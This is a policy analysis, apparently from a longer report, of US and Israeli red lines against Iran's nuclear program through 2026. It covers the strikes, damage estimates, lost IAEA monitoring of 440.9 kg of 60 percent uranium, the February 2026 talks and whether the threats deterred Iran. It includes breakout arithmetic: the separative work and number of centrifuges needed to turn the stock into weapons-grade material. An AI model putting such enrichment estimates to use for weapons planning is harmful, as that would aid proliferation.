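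The other defense redefines imminence. Its supporters argue that if a single bomb could destroy much of a small country, imminence should be judged by when the last good chance to prevent one will pass, rather than by when the enemy will launch it. The *Caroline* test handles this case badly, since a state that waits for a nuclear attack to become imminent may have no means left of stopping it. But the last good chance depends on the striking state's weapons and on how fast the other side rebuilds its missiles. Israel has lighter bombs than the United States, so it would reach that moment sooner and acquire an earlier right to strike. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective defense of Israel, so its legal case rests largely on Israel's.

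### Assurance and the talks

Oman, the mediator, had publicly announced a sixth round of American-Iranian talks for 15 June. Riboua calls that round fictitious, part of an Israeli plan to lull Tehran, but this is hard to reconcile with Oman's announcement. She also says Israel let rumors spread of a quarrel between Netanyahu and Trump, and disguised the cabinet meeting that approved the attack as a discussion of hostages in Gaza.

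This deception worked very well militarily and probably saved Israeli lives, but it damaged deterrence in a way that Riboua does not consider. The threat in Trump's letter implied a promise that Iran could avoid an attack by making a deal before the deadline, or perhaps for as long as serious talks continued, and Iran could not know which. If a scheduled meeting can be cover for a surprise attack, the other side can no longer treat an invitation to negotiate as a sign that it is safe to wait. Next time, its leaders will have more reason to hide material and disperse their commanders before talks begin.

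Defenders of the strikes answer that Iran was using the talks to gain time. Netanyahu said so on the first night, and there is evidence for it. In the four weeks before the attack, Iran added about 32 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, roughly three-quarters of what one bomb requires, while its missile factories were recovering. Defenders also argue that the promise was conditional, and that Iran had refused Trump's demand and his deadline had passed. In their view, a threat that any open negotiation can suspend would be worthless, because the target could keep talking until its program was out of reach.

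That last point seems logically right to me, but it does not show that the attack had to happen that week. Inspectors had visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, so Iran was gaining its extra uranium where they could see it. The interim agreement of 2013 had solved the same problem by freezing much of the program during negotiations.

Israel's wider aims made assurance harder still. Netanyahu told Iranians that the day of their liberation was near, and Israeli aircraft later bombed the state broadcaster, the headquarters of the security forces that suppress protest, and the entrance to Evin prison, which holds dissidents. Israel did not target Khamenei, apparently at Washington's urging. But a ruler who believes his enemies want to remove him has little reason to think surrendering centrifuges will satisfy them. On 13 June, Trump wrote that Iran had "perhaps, a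 second chance." He was offering safety on the same terms as before, but Iran had now seen a deadline enforced and a round of talks pre-empted by bombing.

In April 2026, during the second war, Iranian officials told mediators that they did not want a ceasefire on paper that left the United States and Israel free to attack whenever they liked, according to Axios' *Iran mediators make last-ditch push for 45-day ceasefire* (2026). Their grievances by then went beyond the June 2025 strikes, and the mediators were looking for guarantees that the United States could give.

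## What the strikes destroyed and what inspectors lost sight of

After the strikes of June 2025, President Trump said that Iran's nuclear program had been "obliterated." *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran* (Grajewski, 2025) quotes the response of Ali Shamkhani, a former secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, that the country's "enriched material, indigenous knowledge, and political will" were untouched. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Trump's best fits the enrichment plants, while Shamkhani's concerns three other things a program needs, which may survive the loss of its plants.

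### The enrichment plants

Iran was known to be running three enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and the attacks probably put all of them out of action. Grajewski estimates that Israel's attack on the power supply at Natanz disabled about 15,000 centrifuges there. Centrifuge rotors spin so fast that an uncontrolled slowdown can break them apart. The IAEA also confirmed two impact holes above the underground halls.

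At Fordow, satellite images showed at least six craters on the ridge above the centrifuge halls. The bombs probably went through the rock before exploding and may have done far more damage underground than the images show. Satellites cannot photograph the halls, and no inspector has been back to examine them.

At Isfahan, Israel destroyed Iran's main plant for making uranium hexafluoride gas. The loss would slow a large enrichment program, but it would take years to hold up a small one, because Iran already had about nine tons of enriched uranium in gas form. Israel also destroyed equipment for turning uranium into metal, the form a bomb requires.

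Grajewski thought Iran was more likely to build new plants than to dig out the old ones. Iran may already have many of the parts. The attacks hit the workshops that made new centrifuges, but inspectors had been unable to count the finished machines for years. Nobody outside Iran knows how many were in storage elsewhere.

### Estimates of the delay

Within ten days of the American attack, officials and analysts had put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at anything from a few months to many years. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, estimated a few months. It leaked on 24 June, and the agency stressed that it had low confidence in it. The next day, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that several key sites were destroyed and would take years to rebuild, citing new intelligence from a source that had been reliable in the past. Israel's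 Atomic Energy Commission claimed a delay of "many years."

Grossi told CBS at the end of June that Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges enriching again within months. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman said the strikes had set the program back one to two years, probably closer to two. The Institute for Science and International Security, which works largely from satellite images, did not estimate how long recovery would take. It judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed the enrichment program but warned that Iran still had enriched uranium and uninstalled centrifuges.

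| Date in 2025 | Source | Delay | Evidence offered | What the estimate counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months | First damage reports, low confidence | The program as a whole |
| 25 June | CIA | Years | New intelligence, unpublished | Rebuilding key sites |
| 25 June | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Unpublished | Ability to develop nuclear weapons |
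| 26 June | Grajewski | Several years, or months | Satellite images and public reports | A full rebuilding, or a rush to a weapon |
| Late June | Grossi | Months | The IAEA's knowledge of the program before the attacks | Restarting some enrichment |
| 2 July | Pentagon | One to two years | Internal assessments, unpublished | The program as a whole |

The last column explains much of the disagreement. Iran could need several years to replace the plants at Natanz and Fordow but only months to get a few hundred centrifuges running somewhere else. Grajewski wrote that a careful rebuilding might take several years, while a rush for a weapon might succeed within months if Iran could bring its surviving material and experts together.

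There was also a technical dispute over uranium metal. Ratcliffe told members of Congress that the loss of Iran's only metal conversion plant would take years to overcome. Grajewski said the process was fairly simple chemistry and that Iran could restore it while rebuilding its enrichment capacity. If she is right, the loss of the plant adds little to the delay. A workshop that handles enough metal for one or two bombs also need not closely resemble the plant Israel destroyed.

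The Israeli commission said the achievement could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. Iran had several hundred kilograms of nearly weapons-grade uranium when the war began, so the commission's estimate of many years depended on what had happened to that uranium.

Events since then have not settled who was right. In October 2026 Grossi said he had no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Sixteen months without visible rebuilding is much longer than "a few months," but the early estimates were about how fast Iran could recover, and Iran may have chosen to wait. Any site repaired in view of satellites would have been an obvious target, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Outsiders can also observe only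 the sites they know to watch.

### Expertise and the will to continue

Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that losing so many nuclear scientists at once would set Iran back by a number of years. This is more plausible than similar claims about the killings of 2010 to 2012, which were fewer and spread over two years. Weapons design depends on fewer people than enrichment does, and some of what they know is hard to write down. But Zarka was not a neutral judge, and outsiders have no good way to test his estimate. Grajewski thought that Iran still had many trained people. That is surely correct for enrichment, which Iran had been doing on a large scale for nearly two decades.

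The evidence on political will is mixed. On 25 June 2025, the day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament voted overwhelmingly to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Grajewski found that hard-liners who wanted a bomb and moderates who urged restraint were moving closer together, and that more of the elite now saw the policy of staying just short of a weapon as a miscalculation, because it had harmed Iran without protecting it.

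Yet Iran did not visibly act on that view. By November 2025 its officials were saying that the country was no longer enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If Iran stopped because its plants were in ruins and its skies undefended, it may restart when either changes. The strikes clearly interrupted what Iran was doing, but evidence that they changed its leaders' aims is much harder to find.

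### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, all of it as gas. Inspectors had measured 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest partly from the plants' past output. The stock contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, enough for about ten weapons at 25 kilograms each if Iran enriched it further.

This stock matters more than the plants that made it because so little enrichment work remains. Heinonen estimated that producing one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units. Starting from 60 percent, the standard formula gives about 60 units, if Iran leaves waste enriched to 20 percent. At one unit a year each, 750 basic centrifuges, or fewer of the newer models, could do that work in roughly a month. Natanz alone had about twenty times that number.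 Real plants work less efficiently than the formula assumes, and some U-235 would stay in the waste, so the stock might yield nine bombs instead of ten. But a plant of this size would fit in an inconspicuous building.

Iran also had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which contains more than one bomb's worth of U-235, and about 8.4 tons enriched to 5 percent or less. Inspectors have lost track of that material too.

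In the first days after the strikes, many analysts suspected that Iran had moved its most highly enriched uranium to safety. Grajewski thought Iran had probably removed the stock from Isfahan before the American missiles hit. Satellite images from 19 and 20 June had shown trucks near the tunnel entrances at Fordow, though most seemed to be bringing in earth to seal the tunnels. Opinion has since shifted toward the view that much of the stock never left Isfahan.

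The American missiles hit the entrances to a tunnel complex there, but the tunnels themselves seem to have survived. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed for the first time that the tunnels had held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), which relays Grossi's remarks to the Associated Press, describes satellite images of a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel on 9 June 2025, four days before Israel attacked. The agency suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium and thinks more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent stock may be in the tunnels. Grossi called this his best estimate, but he could not say whether the material was still there or whether the agency's seals were intact.

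Even if he is right, more than 200 kilograms could be elsewhere. Some may be at Natanz, and bombs may have destroyed some at other sites. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story from 27 February 2026, says the IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the stock is intact. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in March Grossi had seen no sign that anyone had moved the uranium at Isfahan, and that in June he described a "widespread impression" that the stock was where it had been before the war. These judgments rest largely on satellite images of tunnel entrances. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at one of the Isfahan entrances in early 2026 but could not tell what the vehicles were doing. A truck could easily carry the roughly 42 kilograms needed for one bomb.

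### The plant that nobody has inspected

The same tunnels may also contain the enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the war began. Inspectors have still not visited the plant. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

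In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant had come under military attack. It did not say where the plant was or whether it had contained uranium. The agency offered to start by examining the design information at another place, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization in Tehran. This would have posed little security risk to Iran beyond disclosing the drawings themselves, but Iran did not agree. In its report of 13 November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned."

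The plant may still be an empty hall, as Grossi suggested earlier. Iran declared it voluntarily, though late, which would be an odd way to begin a secret bomb program. But the calculation above shows why inspectors care about it. If the hall contains even a few working cascades and the uranium is stored nearby, Iran could make weapons-grade material without moving anything where satellites could see it.

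### From daily inspections to almost none

Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation. Inspectors now needed the approval of the Supreme National Security Council, and a member of parliament's presidium said the law barred them unless the security of Iran's nuclear facilities was guaranteed.

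The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to notice within a month if one bomb's worth is missing. On 30 July 2025 it reminded Iran that a check was overdue. In November it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge for all the uranium at the bombed sites. A later visit could establish how much uranium was there, but it might not show what had happened since the last check. If inspectors found 400 of the 441 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the other 41 had been lost in the bombing, lost in handling or taken away.

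Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, by then Iran's foreign minister, tried to restore cooperation in Cairo on 9 September 2025. Iran agreed to report on the bombed sites and their uranium "at the earliest possible time," and the two sides would work out inspection methods for each site. Inspections of undamaged sites would go ahead with advance notice. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* carried Grossi's statement that Iran and the agency would "resume cooperation in a respectful and comprehensive way." The arrangement set no deadline for the report, and Iran never delivered it.

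Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in the 2015 agreement to bring back UN sanctions, which returned on 28 September. They acted because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or accounted for its highly enriched uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press story. The sanctions were partly meant to make Iran reveal where the uranium was. Iran responded by halting the Cairo arrangement, then formally ended it on 20 November after the IAEA's board passed another resolution. The restored UN resolutions, which Iran calls null and void, also order it to suspend all enrichment. The IAEA is supposed to verify that Iran has done so, but it cannot.

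Access to undamaged sites improved after the Cairo arrangement ended. It collapsed again with the attacks of 28 February 2026, when the agency stopped work. The June figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The November figures come from The Business Times and from the Iranian news site Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the agency's report.

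| IAEA report | Undamaged facilities visited | Bombed facilities visited |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | 7 of 13 since the June attacks | None |
| 27 February 2026 | 12 of 13 since the June attacks | None |
| 4 June 2026 | Only the Bushehr power plant since the February attacks | None |
| 13 November 2026 | Only Bushehr, twice in three months | None |

The middle column makes the situation look better than it is, because the undamaged sites were never the main worry. Bushehr is a power station, and the one undamaged site inspectors had still not visited in February 2026 was a reactor in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. Inspectors have had no access to the places that held the uranium enriched to 60 percent, so every report since the war has repeated the figure of 440.9 kilograms, the amount on a single day in June 2025.

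In November 2026 the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. This means that the agency could not rule out diversion, not that it had found any, and it has not said that Iran took any of the uranium for weapons. Tabnak, an Iranian outlet with an interest in making this point, is correct about it. The agency would have written the same sentence whether the stock was untouched in a sealed tunnel or Iran had moved it to a secret plant.

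### Iran's charge that inspections helped the attackers

Iranian officials said the IAEA had made the June 2025 strikes possible by sharing information. They have since accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military attacks. The timing looks suspicious, because Israel attacked the day after the IAEA's board issued its finding of 12 June 2025, and the second war began the day after the agency's report of 27 February 2026, which named the Isfahan tunnels as a storage site. But American and Israeli officers had been planning the first attack for months, and the United States had massed forces in the region before the February report. The United States had also bombed the tunnel entrances eight months before the IAEA confirmed what was inside.

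Inspectors also could not have provided the intelligence for much of what Israel hit. Their work of weighing uranium and checking seals would not have helped Israel find 14 scientists or decide which generals to kill. Israel did not need inspectors to locate Natanz and Fordow, because both locations had been public for years.

A weaker version of the charge, that even honest inspectors could give Iran's enemies a good idea of where to aim, is harder to dismiss. Iran owes the IAEA a special report on the location and condition of its uranium. The agency reports to a board of 35 countries that includes the United States, and journalists often see its confidential reports the same day. In November 2026 the US State Department made the problem worse by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it could tempt inspectors to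 spy. Grossi replied that the agency would try to protect confidential information, but he cannot control what governments do with the reports they receive.

Iran has tied inspections to its own safety since the war of June 2025. It wrote to the IAEA on 2 February 2026 that removing the threats against it "would create the necessary conditions for further cooperation." Grossi replied with the agency's consistent legal position, that the duty to cooperate did not depend on removing threats. The United States and Israel attacked later that month. In November Iran again cited Trump's public threats against its nuclear sites, and its deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, also demanded that the IAEA first condemn the strikes,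 according to JNS's *Iran*.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Some of it probably is, since Iran also refused to explain old uranium traces when it was not being bombed. But Iran now has a stronger military reason for secrecy than before. While its enemies are unsure where the uranium is, they cannot count on destroying it, and Iran can hope to trade it for something. The same uncertainty also gives those enemies a reason to strike any site where they think the uranium might be.

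## The return to war in 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first war ended. A government that has carried out one threat might expect its next to work better, since its enemy can no longer dismiss threats as talk. The second war can be used to check that expectation, but it is a poor test of nuclear red lines because it had so many aims.

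The new threat was simple at first. On 25 June 2025, three days after American bombers hit Fordow, Trump told reporters that a nuclear agreement was unnecessary because the bombs had already destroyed the program. If Iran resumed nuclear work, he said, "We'll have to do something about it" (Jewish Insider, *Trump announces meeting with Iran*, 2025). This was deterrence, because Iran only had to leave its ruined plants alone. The threat then grew. Ward (2026) reported for Reuters that before the second war the United States and Israel had repeatedly warned that they would strike if Iran pressed ahead with its nuclear and missile programs. In February American negotiators also demanded that Iran give up things it already had, which made the threat compellence as well.

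### The build-up and the February talks

In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and the United States began assembling its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Oman mediated three rounds of talks between American and Iranian negotiators in February. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump sent more forces during the talks and suggested that he might order a limited strike to make Iran "negotiate a fair deal."

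The White House wanted Iran to stop all enrichment, dismantle its plants and send its enriched uranium abroad. On 15 February, Netanyahu said that a deal must also allow inspections without notice, limit Iran's missiles to a range of 300 kilometers (too short to reach Israel) and end Iran's support for armed groups in the region.

Iran did not publish the offer it made in Geneva on 26 February, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) describes it based on accounts from officials who knew its contents. Iran would stop enriching for several years, then resume at up to 20 percent with a fixed number of advanced centrifuges, on a scale tied to a ten-year plan for new reactors. It would accumulate no enriched gas and accept broad IAEA monitoring. Araghchi later said Iran had also offered to dilute its 60 percent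 uranium. According to Dawn, Oman's foreign minister, Badr al Busaidi, announced the promise of zero stockpiling the day before the attack.

The military pressure may have helped produce this offer. According to a Toda Peace Institute commentary citing former American diplomats, Iran became more willing to negotiate over its nuclear program as US forces gathered, though it would not move on missiles. But Iran had other reasons to bargain, including the return of UN sanctions and the collapse of its currency, and pausing enrichment was a small concession while its plants were in ruins. Diluting the 60 percent uranium would have been a larger one, because Iran no longer had known plants that could enrich it again.

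American officials said after the attack that Iran had shown "no seriousness to achieve a real deal." They had offered Iran free reactor fuel forever, and it had refused. Witkoff took the refusal as a sign that Iran wanted enrichment for its own sake. Davenport, who wrote the Arms Control Association's analysis from recordings and transcripts of official briefings, replied that Iran had always treated enrichment as a sovereign right. Iran also had little reason to rely on fuel from a government that had left the 2015 agreement and bombed it during talks.

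Davenport, a critic of the war, found that Witkoff had misread important parts of the offer. He described a seven- to eight-year fuel supply at the Tehran research reactor as a disguised stockpile, but the IAEA had listed it in May 2025 as 45.5 kilograms of uranium in finished fuel assemblies. He also objected that a 20 percent ceiling on enrichment would shorten the time to a bomb by two months, apparently without allowing for Iran's promise not to accumulate the uranium gas needed for a breakout. Even Davenport judged the offer too loose to be an effective barrier to a weapon, but she thought it was an opening bid. If her account of Witkoff is right, the threat had drawn concessions from Iran that the American side could not properly assess.

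### The attack and its aims

Al Busaidi said after the Geneva meeting that a deal was within reach, and the two sides agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March. Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with the negotiations. Davenport thinks Trump had probably decided on war before the Geneva round ended. The attack on 28 February killed Khamenei and several of his military advisers. It was the second attack in under nine months to come when another meeting was already scheduled.

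In his address that day, which CTV News published in full, Trump said that the United States had warned Iran after June 2025 "never to resume" its pursuit of nuclear weapons, and that Iran had since tried to rebuild its program. He offered no evidence. Satellite images had shown cleanup at the bombed sites and continued activity at others, but Davenport found no sign in them that Iran had restarted the work most important to building a bomb. Grossi said on 2 March that the IAEA did not see "a structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons."

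Trump also promised to destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, annihilate its navy and stop its allied armed groups from attacking American forces. He told Iranians to "take over your government" once the bombing was over. The military's list of goals, on the US Air University website, covers the missiles, the navy and other security forces, and nuclear weapons, but not the government. The table compares these aims with what the United States and Israel had asked of Iran beforehand.

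| Aim in Trump's address | Demand made of Iran in February | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapon | No enrichment, no enrichment plants, no enriched uranium in the country | No agreement, and no inspection of the uranium |
| Destruction of the missile force | Israel wanted a 300-kilometer limit; American negotiators left the subject to regional talks | Israel worried about new missile production |
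| Destruction of the navy | None in public accounts of the talks | Clashes continuing in the Gulf |
| An end to attacks by allied armed groups | Israel wanted Iran to stop supporting them; American negotiators left the subject to regional talks | Hezbollah and the Houthis fighting again |
| A new government | Nothing that the existing government could concede | Khamenei's son Mojtaba in his father's place |

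Only the first aim concerns a nuclear red line. Even if Iran had accepted every nuclear demand, the United States and Israel could still have cited their four other stated reasons for war.

The missile and nuclear aims overlap. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that missiles and drones would give Iran a "conventional shield" behind which it could practice nuclear blackmail. Israel had reasoned similarly before its June 2025 attack. But Iran received mixed signals about missiles. Public warnings cited them as grounds for an attack, while Witkoff said he had agreed to leave them to regional talks. After the 2026 attack, an American official complained that Iran had refused to discuss missiles.

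Nuclear sites seem to have been a smaller part of this campaign than of the June 2025 campaign. In early March the IAEA confirmed from satellite images that attacks had damaged entrance buildings at the underground Natanz plant. Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026) reports that Isfahan was attacked less heavily than in 2025. It also reports that in late April Grossi said the new enrichment plant there appeared to have escaped damage in both wars, although Iran had earlier told the agency that the plant had been attacked. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* says that the attackers returned to the sites of 2025, which would include Fordow, but describes no damage there. Israel also claimed to have hit a secret underground weapons site. None of these accounts shows that the second war destroyed the 60 percent enriched uranium, which Grossi still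 thought was mostly at Isfahan.

### The ceasefire and the reasons it failed to settle anything

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at energy plants in the Gulf states, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz. In 2012 Netanyahu had told the UN that an American red line had kept Iran from closing the strait. Iran was not under attack then, and keeping the strait open was a way to stay out of a war with the United States. By March 2026 it was already in that war and had lost its leader, so the American threat gave it little reason to keep the strait open.

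Shortly before the April ceasefire, Trump said that American forces would soon complete all their military objectives and would bomb Iran "back to the Stone Age" until then. Pakistan then arranged a two-week ceasefire, which began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. Trump still extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April, and the heaviest fighting was over. A memorandum to end the war was agreed on 17 June and lasted three weeks. After Iranian attacks on merchant ships, Trump declared on 8 July that the ceasefire was finished. Republic World's *'They Lie and They Cheat'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States might end Iran's nuclear program without an agreement, which would be "easier" because Iran broke its word.

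On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The board had found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 and then deferred the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026).

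When the board last referred Iran to the UN Security Council, in 2006, sanctions followed. The 2026 referral was much less likely to have an effect, because Russia and China could veto any new measure and the old sanctions had already returned the year before. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility." Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the United States and Israel had disrupted inspections by bombing and now used "that very disruption as a pretext" for censure. He fairly describes how the gap in inspections began, but this does not explain why Iran has also withheld a written account of its uranium, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged tunnel.

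President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News on 24 September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) adds that Araghchi and Witkoff had negotiated indirectly in New York three days earlier, and that Araghchi said Iran had given the Americans a plan. The talks remained stalled.

### The deadlock in November

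In early November Netanyahu urged Trump to authorize another round of strikes, according to an Associated Press report cited in Rosenberg's *Trump downplays Iran conflict, says new strikes may not be necessary* (2026). Trump answered publicly that American forces were "locked and loaded" but that there might be no reason to use them. He said indirect talks were continuing, including on the buried uranium. On 12 November he wrote that "we don't need a deal with Iran." The New Republic's *Trump Wants to Forget About the Disastrous Iran War* set this post beside his claim of victory the day before, when he told an audience that Iran would need 25 years to rebuild.

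Iran had hardened its position by then. In early November, it argued that it was not legally required to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack, according to The Business Times. At the IAEA board's meeting later that month, Iran, China and Russia jointly set out conditions for a full return of inspectors. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from Al-Manar, the television channel of Iran's ally Hezbollah, quotes their demand for "the removal of all threats of renewed aggression" and "credible assurances" that neither attacks nor threats would recur. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the damaged sites, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian agency ABNA24.

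Iran was asking for assurance and also for an end to the threat itself. The United States could hardly grant both and keep any red line. A narrower promise not to attack while inspectors have access and find the uranium in place would preserve the red line and give Iran something in return for cooperating. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) quotes Grossi's call for "gradual, technical steps." Those steps could lead toward such an arrangement, but Grossi cannot make promises on behalf of the United States or Israel. The day before he spoke, American aircraft struck an Iranian missile site on the island of Qeshm.

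### Proven resolve or renewed delay

Supporters of the June 2025 strikes can argue that they proved American resolve and made the next threat more effective. Iran's known enrichment had stopped, and the terms it offered in February 2026 would have been hard to imagine a year earlier, when it had working plants and a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. But Iran still did not accept zero enrichment when the United States repeated the threat with a much larger force behind it. Doubt about American willingness to bomb can hardly have been the reason. Iran's leaders also had to believe that giving way would keep them safe, and they had reason to doubt this because the United States had joined an attack during earlier talks and Israel openly hoped for their fall.

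Iran's leaders still saw some point in making concessions after the first attack, since they made the February offer after it. The second attack probably did more harm to the prospects of a settlement. Israel had spared Khamenei in June 2025, but he died on the first day of the February 2026 attack, after his government had offered its largest concessions since 2015.

The other reading is that the first strikes only delayed the program, and the United States then had to use force again to extend the delay. Trump's statements support this reading, since he said in June 2025 that the program was gone and eight months later that Iran was rebuilding it. If he was right in February, the bombing had stopped Iran for less than a year. The public evidence favors Davenport and the IAEA, and if they were right, Iran had so far obeyed the warning not to resume and the United States attacked it anyway.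 American officials could still answer that Iran had hidden its uranium from inspectors, so nobody could confirm its restraint, and that it had refused to give up the means of making more.

A further attack may come whether or not Iran enriches again. The Jewish Press' *Trump seeks 'permanent deal' with Tehran* (2026) relays a CBS News report of 20 November that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive. Israel was worried that Iran was rebuilding its missile industry and moving military and nuclear facilities underground. Barak had given a similar reason for urgency in 2011. Moving facilities underground is a sensible precaution for a country that expects more bombing, so each attack gives Iran a reason to do it, and its enemies treat this as grounds for another attack.

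Carrying out a threat also shows how much it hurts the side that made it. The war raised fuel prices, and Trump's party lost control of Congress on 3 November. Vice President JD Vance wrote the next day, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump insisted that he would do it again, and Iranian leaders have good reason to believe him, but they can also see that another American president might not do the same. In June 2025 Trump had dismissed this problem, saying that somebody else would deal with it if Iran resumed its nuclear work after he left office. On 21 November 2026, nine days after writing that no deal was needed, he told Fox News that he wanted a permanent deal in case a later president was "incompetent."

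## Whether the threats deterred Iran

Iran kept enriching uranium through more than a decade of threats, but as far as outsiders can tell it never built a bomb. Critics of the threats cite the enrichment, and defenders the absence of a bomb. Sanctions, religious doctrine or politics in Tehran might have produced much the same record without the threats. Iran was also trying to deter its enemies, and that effort failed more clearly than theirs did, because they attacked its nuclear sites anyway.

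### The seven conditions in 2012, 2021 and 2025

David Abecassis applied the seven conditions for deterrence to AI in his essay for MIRI, but they also fit Iran. One is potency, his term for whether the threatened harm outweighs what the target stands to gain. The table uses Netanyahu's 2012 red line, President Biden's 2021 promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon, and the Trump administration's 2025 demand that Iran stop enriching uranium.

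| Condition | 2012: a bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium | 2021: a nuclear weapon | 2025: any enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bomb without crossing the line | No, Iran could have started from its 3.5 percent stock | Yes, by definition | Nearly, though 60 percent uranium might work in a crude device |
| Monitoring | Yes, at declared plants | Partly, through intelligence agencies | Yes, at declared plants |
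| Clear communication | Mostly | Clear about a bomb, vague about anything less | No, the demand changed and the deadline was ambiguous |
| Credible capability | Doubtful for Israel alone | Yes for the United States | Yes, against the plants |
| Credible will | Unknown | Probably for a bomb, not for enrichment | Apparently not, though the will was real |
| Sufficient potency | Enough for a cheap concession | Perhaps enough to prevent a bomb | Not enough to end enrichment |
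| Responsive target | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2012 red line did not meet the first condition, and Israel's bombs could do little damage to Fordow, yet Iran held down its stockpile the following spring. Iran gave up very little by doing so, because it was converting uranium gas into powder that it wanted for reactor fuel and could convert back later. A doubtful threat may be enough to win such a small concession. In 2025 the United States and Israel had far more capability and, as it turned out, the will to use it, but they were asking Iran to give up its whole enrichment program.

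The 2021 red line was almost impossible to get around, but it left Iran free to do anything short of building a bomb, including enriching uranium to 60 percent.

Iran's leaders may not have responded to pressure at all, although the last row suggests they did. In Small Wars Journal, Naficy argues that they see pain as confirmation that the West is hostile and that only self-reliance will save them. He traces this belief to the Iran–Iraq War, when Iraq used chemical weapons and other countries did little about it. If he is entirely right, a heavier threat could only have made Iran's leaders more stubborn.

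But Iran did respond to pressure in early 2024, as Brewer describes in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* Western officials had warned privately that they might react more seriously to Iran's growing stock of 60 percent uranium. In January an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers, and the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Iran made its allied militias in those two countries stop their attacks. Between January and March it also diluted some of its 60 percent uranium for the first time, though too little to affect breakout time. Naficy himself observes that Iran's currency moves almost at once when talks with Washington look likely, and that the government wants sanctions relief. Iran's leaders evidently weighed the consequences of their actions, but they valued keeping enrichment very highly.

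Abecassis's list also assumes that only one state is making threats, but Iran faced two, the United States and Israel, with different red lines. In June 2025 Iran had not built a nuclear weapon, so it had not crossed the line Biden had set, but Israel attacked anyway. Even a firm American assurance would have protected Iran only if Washington could also restrain Israel.

### Continued enrichment and the missing bomb

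The growth of the stock is the simplest evidence that threats failed. Iran also moved closer to a bomb in less visible ways. Brewer reports that around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing computer modeling, metallurgical research and work with the kind of conventional explosives used in a nuclear device. By July, the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a crude device, presumably because it would be faster to build. American officials still did not think Iran had decided to build a bomb.

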